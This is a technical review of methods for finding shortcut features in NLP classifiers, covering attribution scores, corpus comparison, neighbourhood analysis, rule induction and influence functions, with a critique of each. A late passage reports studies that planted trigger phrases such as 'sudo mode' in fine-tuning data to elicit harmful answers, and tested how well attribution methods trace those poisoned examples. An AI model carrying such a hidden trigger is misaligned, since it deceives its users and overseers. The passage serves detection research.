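Du and colleagues conclude that the models overuse words that co-occur with the labels, but they give no chance rate for comparison. The head is only 5 per cent of the vocabulary, but its words are common, so random picks from the running text would land on it much more than 5 per cent of the time. If head words made up 30 per cent of the tokens, which is plausible given how much of English consists of function words, random picks would include a head word 30 per cent of the time with one pick, 51 per cent with two and 66 per cent with three. The reported figures for MultiNLI are nearly the same, so they don't establish that the model prefers the head. They also can't show how much the model depends on negation in particular,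 because they count negation together with commas and "the".

A second result is harder to attribute to chance. In MultiNLI, the highest-scored word was in the hypothesis for 75.8 per cent of entailments, 94.6 per cent of contradictions and 96.3 per cent of neutral pairs, although hypotheses are usually shorter than premises. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 84 to 99.9 per cent of examples, depending on the label. Crowd workers wrote both the hypotheses and the claims, so one would expect artifacts there.

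This doesn't show that the models ignored the other text. Du and colleagues computed the gradients with respect to BERT's output vectors, which feed into a small classifier on top, rather than the word embeddings. BERT has already mixed information from the premise into the hypothesis's output vectors, so a high score for a hypothesis word could reflect a comparison with the premise. In one of their examples, the premise mentions raising national saving to 19, the hypothesis gives the current figure as 18, and the model wrongly predicts entailment with a high score on "18". Du and colleagues call the number a shortcut, but a reader would also need to look at "18" to spot the contradiction.

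The same scores are used to calculate a shortcut degree, b, for each training example. The first part, u, is 1 if either of the two highest-scored words is in the head and 0 otherwise. The second part, v, is based on the idea that models learn shortcuts early, so it compares the model after one pass through the training data with the finished model. If both predict the same label, v is the cosine similarity between their attribution scores for the example, which is 1 when the scores are proportional. Otherwise, v is 0. The shortcut degree b is u + v, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

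Du and colleagues then trained a second copy of the model on softened versions of the first copy's predictions. They raised each label's probability to the power 1 − b, where b is the example's shortcut degree, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. At b = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. At b = 1, all three become a third. These softened targets encourage the second copy to make less confident predictions on examples with a high shortcut degree.

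The second copy's accuracy indirectly tests whether the shortcut degree marks the right examples. It scored 77.1 per cent on MultiNLI's Hard examples, against 75.4 for the original model. It scored 58.0 per cent, against 52.2, on HANS, a test set that a model fails if it equates word overlap with entailment. When the researchers assigned the shortcut degrees to examples at random, accuracy on the Hard examples fell to 73.7 per cent, but accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.3. The degrees evidently carry some information, although softening the labels of arbitrary examples produced about half of the gain on HANS.

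Du and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting a rare form of quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10 per cent of the entailment examples. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then labelled every Hard example that contained the mark as entailment, whatever its true label. This is much better evidence of reliance than the overlap figures are for "not". The experiment would also have been a good test of integrated gradients, since the shortcut was known, but the paper reports the model's accuracy and not how highly integrated gradients ranked the mark.

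In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz applied the procedure to five pre-trained models and eight datasets, checking the three highest-scored tokens of each text. They counted between 51 and 97 per cent of predictions as relying on shortcuts, and took any figure above 50 per cent to be more than chance. But with three tokens per text, chance alone could easily give more than 50 per cent. They found that for some models the share fell during training on the task, especially on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model can't have learned a dataset's shortcuts before training on it, so this fall is a sign that much of the overlap is coincidental.

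Bihani and Rayz's worked example marks both "!" and "awesome" as shortcuts in "This is awesome!". They regard "awesome" as the more dependable of the two, and they grant that "President" and "Minister" can be genuine cues to the "World" category in a news dataset. But the procedure cannot separate genuine cues from spurious ones, because a genuine cue will normally also correlate with the label and score highly.

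### Comparing corpora and swapping synonyms

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to separate genuine from spurious words automatically. They reasoned that "good" and "terrible" should matter to a sentiment classifier on any kind of review, while "Spielberg" should matter only on film reviews.

Wang and colleagues start with BERT's attention weights. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. For every other token, they take the attention weight that the special token gives it in the last layer, averaged over BERT's parallel attention mechanisms. They multiply this weight by the probability of the predicted label, and make the result negative if the prediction is negative. A word with an attention weight of 0.3 scores 0.27 in a sentence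 that the model labels positive with probability 0.9, and −0.24 in one that it labels negative with probability 0.8. The word's importance is its average score over all occurrences.

The sign here comes from the prediction for the whole sentence, so a neutral word that receives high attention and usually appears in positive reviews looks the same as a word of praise. Lopardo and colleagues also showed that attention is a doubtful measure of influence. However, replacing it with integrated gradients made little difference to the final lists, which suggests that the later steps mostly determine which words appear on them.

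Rare words can get a high average by chance, so the method subtracts a penalty of λ/log(1 + c) from the logarithm of the importance, where c is the word's frequency. The user chooses λ. Only 28 of the top 50 words are the same at λ = 4 and λ = 10. Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, but a developer reading the list would notice the difference.

The second step applies the same model to a pair of corpora, rescales the importance scores on each to run from 0 to 1, and ranks words by the difference between their two scores. One pair was film reviews from SST2 and restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and the other was Amazon reviews of kitchen goods and of electronics. A word that scores 0.95 on films and 0.20 on restaurants gets 0.75, while one that scores 0.95 on both gets 0.

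This step also promotes words that are legitimate cues for only one subject, such as "ambitious" as praise for a film or "delicious" as praise for a meal. The third step therefore replaces each suspect word with related words from a thesaurus-like set of embeddings and two databases, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. If accuracy barely changes, the word is removed from the list. In a negative review of a bread container, changing "bread" to "loaf" made the prediction positive. In a positive review of a remote control, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" made it negative.

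To judge the lists, Wang and colleagues showed each word to three crowd workers, along with several sentences containing it, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. A "no" confirmed the word as a shortcut. The table gives the share of confirmed shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Corpus | After attention | After comparing corpora | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
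| SST2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing corpora hardly helped on SST2, where it raised the number of shortcuts in the top 50 from one to two. Film critics have their own vocabulary of praise, such as "heartfelt" and "thought-provoking", which probably stayed on the list after the comparison with Yelp for the same reason as "ambitious". Swapping synonyms raised the number to 16. On kitchen reviews, 39 of the 50 words were shortcuts before any filtering.

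The confirmed shortcuts for kitchen reviews are mainly utensils and brands, such as "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "Zojirushi". Those for Yelp include "patio", "burgers" and "bartenders", and those for SST2 include "sitcom", "seal" and "recycled". "Recycled" is debatable, because a critic who calls a plot recycled is complaining about it.

A shortcut is a word that the model uses but shouldn't. These precision figures cover only the second condition, because the workers judged whether a word should matter, not whether the model used it. Most English words don't determine sentiment, so a random list of words would probably score higher than 0.32. The SST2 list is more useful than a random one because its words also had high importance scores, averaging 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and because replacing them changed the accuracy.

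The synonym test has weaknesses too. If a model has learned that "film" and "movie" both signal a positive review, swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the test misses both shortcuts. A word that is genuinely relevant to the label can fail the test if its replacement is rarer or milder. Some replacements aren't really synonyms, as with "ipod" and "iPhone".

Wang and colleagues also tested a case where the suspect words were known in advance. They trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using a dataset from which earlier researchers had removed about nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender predicted occupation. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were on those researchers' list of twelve gendered words, and nine of the twelve were in the top 50. Yet masking the identified words in both the training and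 the test data lowered accuracy only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent, perhaps because the biographies contain other signs of gender or because the two jobs are easy to tell apart anyway.

Comparing corpora can't expose a shortcut that both corpora share, which is a serious problem for artifacts that come from how people annotate. Negation is typical of contradictions in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a negation word could score 0.9 on each and get a difference of 0, just as a genuine word would. Du and colleagues trace such artifacts to strategies and a limited vocabulary that crowd workers share, so new workers with the same instructions would probably reproduce them. Proebsting and Poliak's results for GPT-4 suggest that even a different kind of writer may not help.

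The same doubt applies to the perfect precision on kitchen reviews. The electronics reviews come from the same website and probably from many of the same people, so the comparison picks out words about kitchen products, such as saucepans, but misses words that reflect the habits of Amazon reviewers. Comparing two corpora made in different ways would be more informative. SNLI and MPE are one such pair, since MPE takes its hypotheses from existing captions. But such corpora also differ in other ways, so genuine words will vary in importance too, and for many tasks a second corpus doesn't exist.

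### Human labels and shifted neighbours

People can also label the words at the start and leave a program to generalise from their labels, as Wang and Culotta (2020) did in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each word a single coefficient, and kept the words with the largest coefficients. In a film-review classifier, "seagal", for the action star Steven Seagal, had a larger coefficient than "failure". Two annotators then marked words as genuine or spurious. A word was genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. They agreed on about 96 per cent of the words.

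A second classifier learns to predict these judgements from evidence in the corpus. For each sentence that contains the word, Wang and Culotta look for another sentence with a different word in a similar context, using BERT to measure similarity. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Under the direction of spielberg" matches "under the direction of kevin", and both reviews are positive. With labels of 1 and −1, the average effect of a word w over its N sentences is

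τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

where yₛ is the label of a sentence and yₛ* that of its match. The first pair contributes 2 and the second 0. Good matches are often missing from a small corpus, so the classifier also receives the similarity of the matches, the word's coefficient and several other features. In the film reviews, the average similarity of the matches carried more weight than the effect itself.

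Wang and Culotta's word classifier separated spurious words from genuine ones moderately well. Its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.66 on Kindle book reviews to 0.82 on toxic Wikipedia comments. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and applied it to another for the same task, it scored between 0.70 and 0.74. A few hundred labelled words from one source can therefore give a rough ordering of the words in another. The classifier's mistakes included labelling "parasites" in toxic comments and "benefits" in book reviews as spurious.

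Removing words in order of their predicted spuriousness improved performance on test sentences where the spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. The gain was up to 20 per cent on film reviews and up to 30 per cent on book reviews. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on sentences where the word pointed to the right label, and because these were more common, overall performance declined. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how much a developer expects future texts to differ from the training data.

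People supply the standard in this scheme, but the matched texts still come from the biased corpus. That works for "Spielberg" because enough films by less admired directors got good reviews. It would work less well for NLI, where "The man is sleeping", labelled a contradiction, would match "The man is walking", labelled an entailment. "Sleeping" would then appear to have a large effect, although the correct label depends entirely on the premise.

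Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, needed neither labelled words nor a second corpus. They used the pre-trained model as a record of what words meant before training on the task. The method feeds each token to RoBERTa on its own, takes the average output of the last layer as the token's representation, and finds the 100 tokens with the most similar representations. It does this before and after training. If the neighbours have moved from one class to the other, the token has probably picked up a meaning from the labels. The spurious score is

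(1/K) Σ |f*(Nᵢ before) − f*(Nᵢ after)|

where K is 100, Nᵢ is the token's i-th neighbour and f* is a reference classifier's probability for one of the two classes.

To test this, Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before training, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards. The score for "movie" was 67.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on unfiltered reviews, while "film" scored 0.03 in both models. The model had learned the shortcut. It labelled 95.7 per cent of the filtered test reviews correctly, but only 53.3 per cent of unfiltered ones that contained the suspect words.

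In that experiment the reference classifier was trained on unbiased data, which a developer looking for unknown shortcuts won't have. For natural data, Chew and colleagues used the suspect model as the reference. On a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the highest-scoring word was "Canada". Its neighbours before fine-tuning were Spain, Australia and other places, and afterwards they included "hypocrisy" and "stupid". If the model had learned to treat all countries as toxic, it would have rated the old neighbours as toxic as the new ones, and "Canada" would have scored low. The method would also miss any bias the model already had from pre-training, since it takes the original neighbours as its standard.

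Human judges confirmed 53 per cent of the top 50 words on SST2 as spurious, which Chew and colleagues compare with Wang and colleagues' 32 per cent. But the two studies asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether a word determined the sentiment in the sentences shown. Chew and colleagues asked whether it was causally related to the task's labels, giving "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one. People may well judge a word unrelated on its own but change their minds when they see it in a review. The words confirmed as spurious include "taste", "problem" and even "not", which reverses the sentiment of almost any sentence it is added to.

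### Tests on new data and in borrowed contexts

*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) identifies shortcuts without asking people to judge words. It combines integrated gradients with input reduction, which removes the least important tokens one at a time for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining tokens form a candidate rule, such as "not → contradiction". The candidate counts as a shortcut if it leads to wrong predictions on data from a different distribution.

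For NLI, most of the tokens in these rules came from the hypothesis, and negation often led to "contradiction". The method also found the rules "soon → neutral" and "is, always → neutral", which the paper presents as previously unknown. They fit the pattern for neutral hypotheses that Gururangan and colleagues described. But there was no list of true shortcuts to check the rules against, so nobody knows how many the method missed.

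For sentiment, almost all the rules contained words such as "worst" and "Excellent". *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* accepts these as shortcuts because the words are necessary but not sufficient for the label, and it rejects Wang and colleagues' division of words into genuine and spurious. Gardner and colleagues similarly hold that no single word should decide a label. The paper's position is consistent, but a developer looking for words such as "Spielberg" gets a list full of words such as "worst" and has to sort it by hand. The results also depend on the choice of new data. If the new data came from crowd workers who followed the same instructions, a rule based on negation could keep working and go undetected.

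*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a phrase controls the prediction when its surroundings change. The method collects word sequences that occur often in the training data and keeps those that correlate with one of the model's predictions, as measured by a normalised form of PMI. It then inserts each sequence into what remains of other training texts, choosing contexts for which the model's probability is close to 0.5. If the average probability of the expected label exceeds 0.7, the sequence becomes a rule. One rule for a BERT classifier of film reviews was "because he's → negative".

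This last check removed 50 of 67 candidates on SST2 but only 3 of 130 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the model decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. The test texts are often barely English, such as "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released", so a model's response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real reviews.

Zhang and colleagues checked the rules by measuring how highly LIME ranked their words in texts where the rules applied. For film reviews, agreement was 0.913 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.923 for sequences chosen by correlation alone. Agreement with LIME therefore didn't distinguish sequences that passed the insertion test from those that only correlated with the predictions.

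Explicit rules have an advantage over highlighted words because they specify the shortcut. If "this" and "book" both score highly in twenty reviews, the shortcut might be either word, the pair, or something else the reviews share. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) criticizes attribution methods in general for not stating the feature behind a shortcut, which makes it difficult to say whether they can find the same patterns as other methods.

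DISCO's main result comes from planted sequences such as "one two three four". Zhang and colleagues put these into 20 or 80 per cent of the training texts, with 60 or 90 per cent of the altered texts sharing a label. According to the abstract, the method found every planted shortcut on MultiRC. According to the results section, it succeeded when 80 per cent of the texts were altered and 90 per cent of those shared a label, but even then SST2 was an exception. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the sequences hurt performance. The abstract gives a drop of 18.8 per cent, while the results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal.

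Natural artifacts can be much rarer than that, as negation is in SNLI. The planted sequences were also four words long, and the search on film reviews and MultiRC's passages covered only sequences of at least four tokens, so it could not have found a single planted word. The detection rate measures only how many planted sequences appeared on the final list, not how many of the other rules were worth reading.

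DISCO does not identify which rules are spurious, because Zhang and colleagues consider the question subjective. They gave the rules to four machine learning developers and asked which were wrong reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely about the rules for MultiRC, one of which was almost entirely punctuation. For an LSTM trained on SST2, whose rules included "n't → negative", their agreement was slightly worse than chance.

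## Influential training examples as an alternative in NLI

A list of words or phrases cannot contain a shortcut that is a relation between two sentences. The best-known example in NLI is equating word overlap with entailment, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set to expose in 2019. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but only half of the 30,000 premises entail their hypotheses. For example, "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager" but not "The manager encouraged the secretary", which uses the same words.

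Token scores handle this badly. Suppose a toy model outputs the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. For the entailed pair above, the output is 5/5. Deleting "secretary" from the hypothesis leaves 4/4, so the hypothesis word scores zero. Deleting it from the premise leaves 4/5, so the premise word scores 0.2, as do "encouraged" and "manager". LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. If it treats the pair as one text, the overlap stays complete in every altered copy that has any hypothesis words left, so all the words score about zero even though the model uses only overlap.

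Even the scores of 0.2 are ambiguous, because a model that understood the sentences would also rely on "secretary", "encouraged" and "manager". This model differs in that it ignores "was" and "by", which determine who encouraged whom. But readers of a highlighted text overlook the words that aren't highlighted.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for the cause of a prediction in the training data. Methods that rank training examples by their influence on one prediction are called instance attribution methods.

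### The influence function and its substitutes

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. With 10,000 training examples, that takes 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model:

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is the test input, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the label a high probability. For the test input, Han and colleagues use the label that the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. The formula has three parts:

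- **The training gradient, ∇L(z)**, describes how strongly the example pulls on each of the model's parameters. Token attribution uses gradients with respect to the embeddings instead.
- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹**, turns this pull into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the other training examples hold the parameters in place, and where it is flat, a small pull moves them a long way.
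- **The test gradient, ∇L(t)**, turns the movement into a change in the loss on the test input.

A positive score means that the example supports the prediction, so removing it should lower the model's confidence.

This is guaranteed only if the loss is strictly convex and training has reached its minimum, and neither holds for BERT. Damping, a common remedy, adds a small number to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a suitable inverse. The matrix is also far too large to store. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, estimated its size at about 12 petabytes for BERT. Both groups used an algorithm called LiSSA, which estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient in many small steps without building the matrix. Han and colleagues still needed about ten minutes per test input to score 10,000 training examples.

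Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared influence functions with substitutes that take less computation. Some omit the Hessian, and others, including relative influence, use the cosine, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. An invented model with two parameters shows the difference. Its test gradient is (1, 1), and its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. Example A, which the model still gets badly wrong, has the gradient (6, 0). Example B has the same gradient as the test input.

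| Method | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Gradient dot product | ∇L(t) · ∇L(z) | 6 | 2 |
| Relative influence | cos(H^(−1/2) ∇L(t), H^(−1/2) ∇L(z)) | 0.45 | 1 |
| Gradient cosine | cos(∇L(t), ∇L(z)) | 0.71 | 1 |

The two methods without normalisation rank A first because its gradient is long. The two with normalisation rank B first.

The substitute that needs the least computation compares the vectors that the network computes for each text just before the output layer, and retrieves the training examples whose vectors are nearest to that of the test input. It uses neither gradients nor training labels. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that scoring SST2's 1,821 test sentences would take six days with an influence function over BERT's top five layers, and 0.2 seconds with nearest neighbours. They concede that a similar example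 may have had no influence.

### Influence and token scores compared

Han and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model for sentiment and another for NLI, using 10,000 examples for each and freezing the first eight of the model's twelve layers. The sentiment model labelled 89.6 per cent of SST2's development sentences correctly. For NLI, they merged MultiNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment". The NLI model's accuracy was 84.6 per cent, compared with roughly 65 per cent for always predicting non-entailment.

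They first checked the influence scores by removing a tenth of the training data, retraining the model and measuring its confidence in its original prediction.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment (%) | Change in confidence, NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most negative influence | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Influence nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
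| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The thousand examples with the most positive scores clearly affected the predictions. The check provides much less evidence about their order, which matters because a developer would read only the first few.

Han and colleagues compared influence with gradient times input. From each test input, they took the tokens with the most positive, median and most negative gradient-times-input scores, then found the training examples that contained each token and had the predicted label. In sentiment classification, examples containing the token with the most positive score tended to have more influence than the others, but in NLI the pattern was roughly the opposite.

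For the other comparison, they deleted one of the three tokens from the test input and recomputed the influence scores. The table shows how much of the top 0.1 per cent of training examples (ten examples) stayed the same.

| Token deleted | Sentiment (%) | NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| Median | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Most negative | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Han and colleagues expected the most positive token to make the largest difference, because deleting it should weaken or change the prediction. This happened in sentiment classification but not in NLI, so they conclude that the two kinds of explanation agree on the first task but not the second. However, in both tasks the tokens with extreme scores made more difference than the median token. In NLI, the methods seem to agree roughly on which tokens matter but disagree on the direction of their effect.

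The disagreement also doesn't show which method is right. The NLI test inputs were 30 HANS examples, so the disagreement could be due to the odd sentences in HANS rather than to NLI in general.

### Plotting influence against overlap

For the test input about the manager and the secretary, several of the most influential training examples were sentence pairs that share most of their words. One supporting example paired "Because you're having fun" with itself, and another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". The strongest opposing examples also had high overlap but were labeled non-entailment. None of these pairs is about the same subject as the test input, so the overlap is fairly easy to notice.

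To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted all the training examples for each test input, with influence on one axis and the overlap rate on the other. If the model uses overlap, pairs with high overlap should collect at both ends of the influence scale, because entailments among them support the shortcut and non-entailments oppose it. The points should then form a U shape, which one can detect by fitting

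overlap = a + b·s + c·s²

where s is the influence score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive c indicates more overlap at the extremes, and a feature that is unrelated to influence should give a c of about zero. At c = 0.0033, the last term adds about 8 percentage points of overlap at five standard deviations from the mean. The same fit works for negation in place of overlap.

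| Test inputs | c for overlap (× 10⁻³) | c for negation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 | |
| HANS, model predicts non-entailment | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
| HANS, original hypotheses | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS, negated hypotheses | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are almost identical. Han and colleagues infer that the model still recognises the overlap when it predicts non-entailment. But the similarity is a problem for the measure, which was meant to show how far the model exploits an artifact in each example. If c is the same whether or not the prediction follows the shortcut, it can't show that the shortcut determined a particular prediction.

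On the 50 ordinary pairs, c is about a fifth of its value on HANS. Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap in natural text. A simpler possible explanation is that ordinary pairs have less overlap to rely on. In the paper's typical example, the premise calls a man "a draft dodger" and the hypothesis begins "They dodged the draft". The two sentences share only the word "draft". Comparing natural pairs with high and low overlap would have been more informative.

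For the last two rows, Han and colleagues negated the hypotheses of the HANS examples labelled entailment, so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor". Training examples with a negation had tended to have little influence on the original predictions but gained influence after the edit, and c for negation turned positive. The coefficient for overlap fell by more than 80 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the two artifacts as competing.

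The change for negation is good evidence that the influence scores respond to the cue. The change for overlap is harder to interpret because the edit also reduced the overlap. The premise contains all five words of the original hypothesis, but only four of the seven words in the negated one. A premise such as "The lawyers who did not see the bankers saw the professor" would have introduced negation while keeping the overlap complete.

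Han and colleagues caution that finding an artifact in the most influential training examples doesn't prove that the model exploited it, although an artifact the model did exploit should appear there.

### Which methods retrieve overlapping pairs

Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated the overlap test with 1,000 HANS examples and more methods. They took the examples that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, where it had most likely relied on the shortcut, and measured the average overlap rate of the training pairs that each method ranked highest. All the methods except nearest neighbours used only the parameters of BERT's last layer.

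| Method | Overlap, top pair | Overlap, top ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours, dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Relative influence | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |

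The table suggests that normalisation matters more than the choice between similarity and gradients, though the paper presents the results mainly as a success for similarity. The two normalised gradient methods come within a point or so of the best nearest-neighbour methods, while the dot product does poorly whether it compares gradients or representations. Nearest neighbours from sentence-BERT, which was not trained on this task, do no better than random selection. BERT's representations therefore seem to have picked up overlap through fine-tuning, which is some evidence that the model learned the cue.

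Another experiment in the paper shows why normalisation matters. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each SST2 training sentence as its own test input, so a sensible method should rank that sentence first. Nearest neighbours with Euclidean distance or cosine did so every time, and relative influence did so for 95.8 per cent of the sentences, but the influence function did so for only 0.01 per cent. A few training examples with very large gradients topped its list whatever the test input was, so a developer using it would keep reading much the same examples.

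Influential training examples do affect predictions. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top 500 training examples for a MultiNLI test input and retrained, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.45 for the gradient dot product and 0.41 for the influence function, compared with 0.31 for the best nearest-neighbour method and 0.03 for random removal. When they removed only 50 examples, the drop was 0.09 to 0.11 for nearest neighbours, but 0.02 for the gradient dot product and 0.04 for the influence function. Evidently, a method can find examples that affect a prediction without finding ones that would show a reader the shortcut.

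The results for plain influence functions partly conflict with those of Han and colleagues, whose coefficients came from the same formula. Han and colleagues calculated influence over more of BERT's layers and fitted a curve to all 10,000 training examples. A curve may bend clearly even if the ten examples at its end have little more overlap than average. The numbers from Pezeshkpour and colleagues are more relevant to a developer who reads only those ten.

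### The need to suspect an artifact first

Even the best methods retrieve pairs with an average overlap of about 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. In a seven-word hypothesis, that means about four shared words instead of three. A developer who suspects overlap can measure the difference, but one who doesn't would probably read the ten pairs without noticing it.

Han and colleagues knew what to measure because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already identified overlap as a likely shortcut and mentioned negation as another. One can fit the same curve for any computable feature, such as hypothesis length or the presence of a question mark, but someone has to think of the feature first. Trying hundreds of features would also produce some positive coefficients by chance, and the paper proposes no threshold to separate these from real ones. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to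 Detect Artifacts* tries to reduce the guesswork by highlighting tokens inside the retrieved examples.

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on overlap can also test this more directly by running the model on HANS and counting how often it wrongly predicts entailment. Influence scores additionally link predictions to particular training examples, which helps in repairing the data if the scores are accurate.

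### Reliability in fine-tuned language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the influence calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Later tests of influence scores have had mixed results.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and checked how often each method ranked a training example of the expected kind first. For sentences expressing one of five emotions, that meant a sentence with the same emotion. Influence functions and the gradient dot product were right 27 to 44 per cent of the time, while similarity between the models' internal representations was right 89 to 92 per cent of the time.

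In another test, closer to the problem of shortcuts, they inserted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" into training prompts so that these phrases would elicit harmful answers. With a single trigger, the gradient-based methods found an example containing it 72 to 82 per cent of the time. With five different triggers, they found an example with the right trigger 16 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for similarity.

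One proposed reason is damping. If the Hessian carries information about only a few directions, adding a constant to its diagonal makes the inverse almost proportional to the identity matrix, and the influence function is then close to a scaled gradient dot product. This fits Pezeshkpour and colleagues' finding that omitting the Hessian barely changed the rankings. But the tests also favour similarity, because an example counts as influential in them if it resembles the test input in the expected way.

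Similarity did worse when harmless training examples contained the same trigger as the poisoned ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions in which a trigger led to a wrong answer in certain contexts and appeared with correct answers in others. Similarity ranked the poisoned examples better than chance, but it selected the harmless trigger examples about twice as often as random selection did.

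The best method in that test was TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. Its average precision was 0.48 using the loss on the whole response and 0.87 using the logit of the answer, compared with about 0.1 for random selection. When the researchers removed the top tenth of examples in the answer-logit ranking and retrained the model, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.9 per cent to about 5 per cent.

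This matters for HANS, where high-overlap pairs labelled non-entailment correspond to the harmless trigger examples. They resemble the pairs the model learned the shortcut from, but they are evidence against it. A nearest-neighbour search doesn't use the training labels, so it may well return both kinds.

The influence of training examples is also hard to estimate for shortcuts because many examples teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that a gradient method called TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Similarity did poorly throughout, unlike in the 2024 tests. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may miss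 a group of redundant examples if only removing the whole group has a measurable effect. Thousands of overlapping pairs in MultiNLI could form such a group.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the usual training loss. Its gradient is that of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. At p = 0.99, the loss gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The same factor applies to a classifier's labels, so a pair that the model confidently gets right through overlap has a very small gradient. That would help explain why examples with a high loss dominated the unnormalised rankings on MultiNLI. Using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the highest-scored tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The tests covered invented facts and a fact-tracing benchmark,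 so the benefit for classifier shortcuts is unknown.

High scores also don't reliably predict the effect of deleting the examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked training examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four language models, deleting the top or bottom 2.5 per cent, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour more than rewriting random ones. The selected examples were therefore relevant, even though their scores predicted the effect of removal badly. Han and colleagues had more success with removal, but they removed 10 per cent of the data and measured confidence on the same input they had used for the ranking.

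Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reached a similar view of relevance by training GPT-2 models from scratch with and without sentences of a certain kind. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential training sentences had the same construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, although a plain word-matching search found reflexive sentences perfectly. Many of the other influential sentences were related to reflexives, as "the boy hurt his knee" is.

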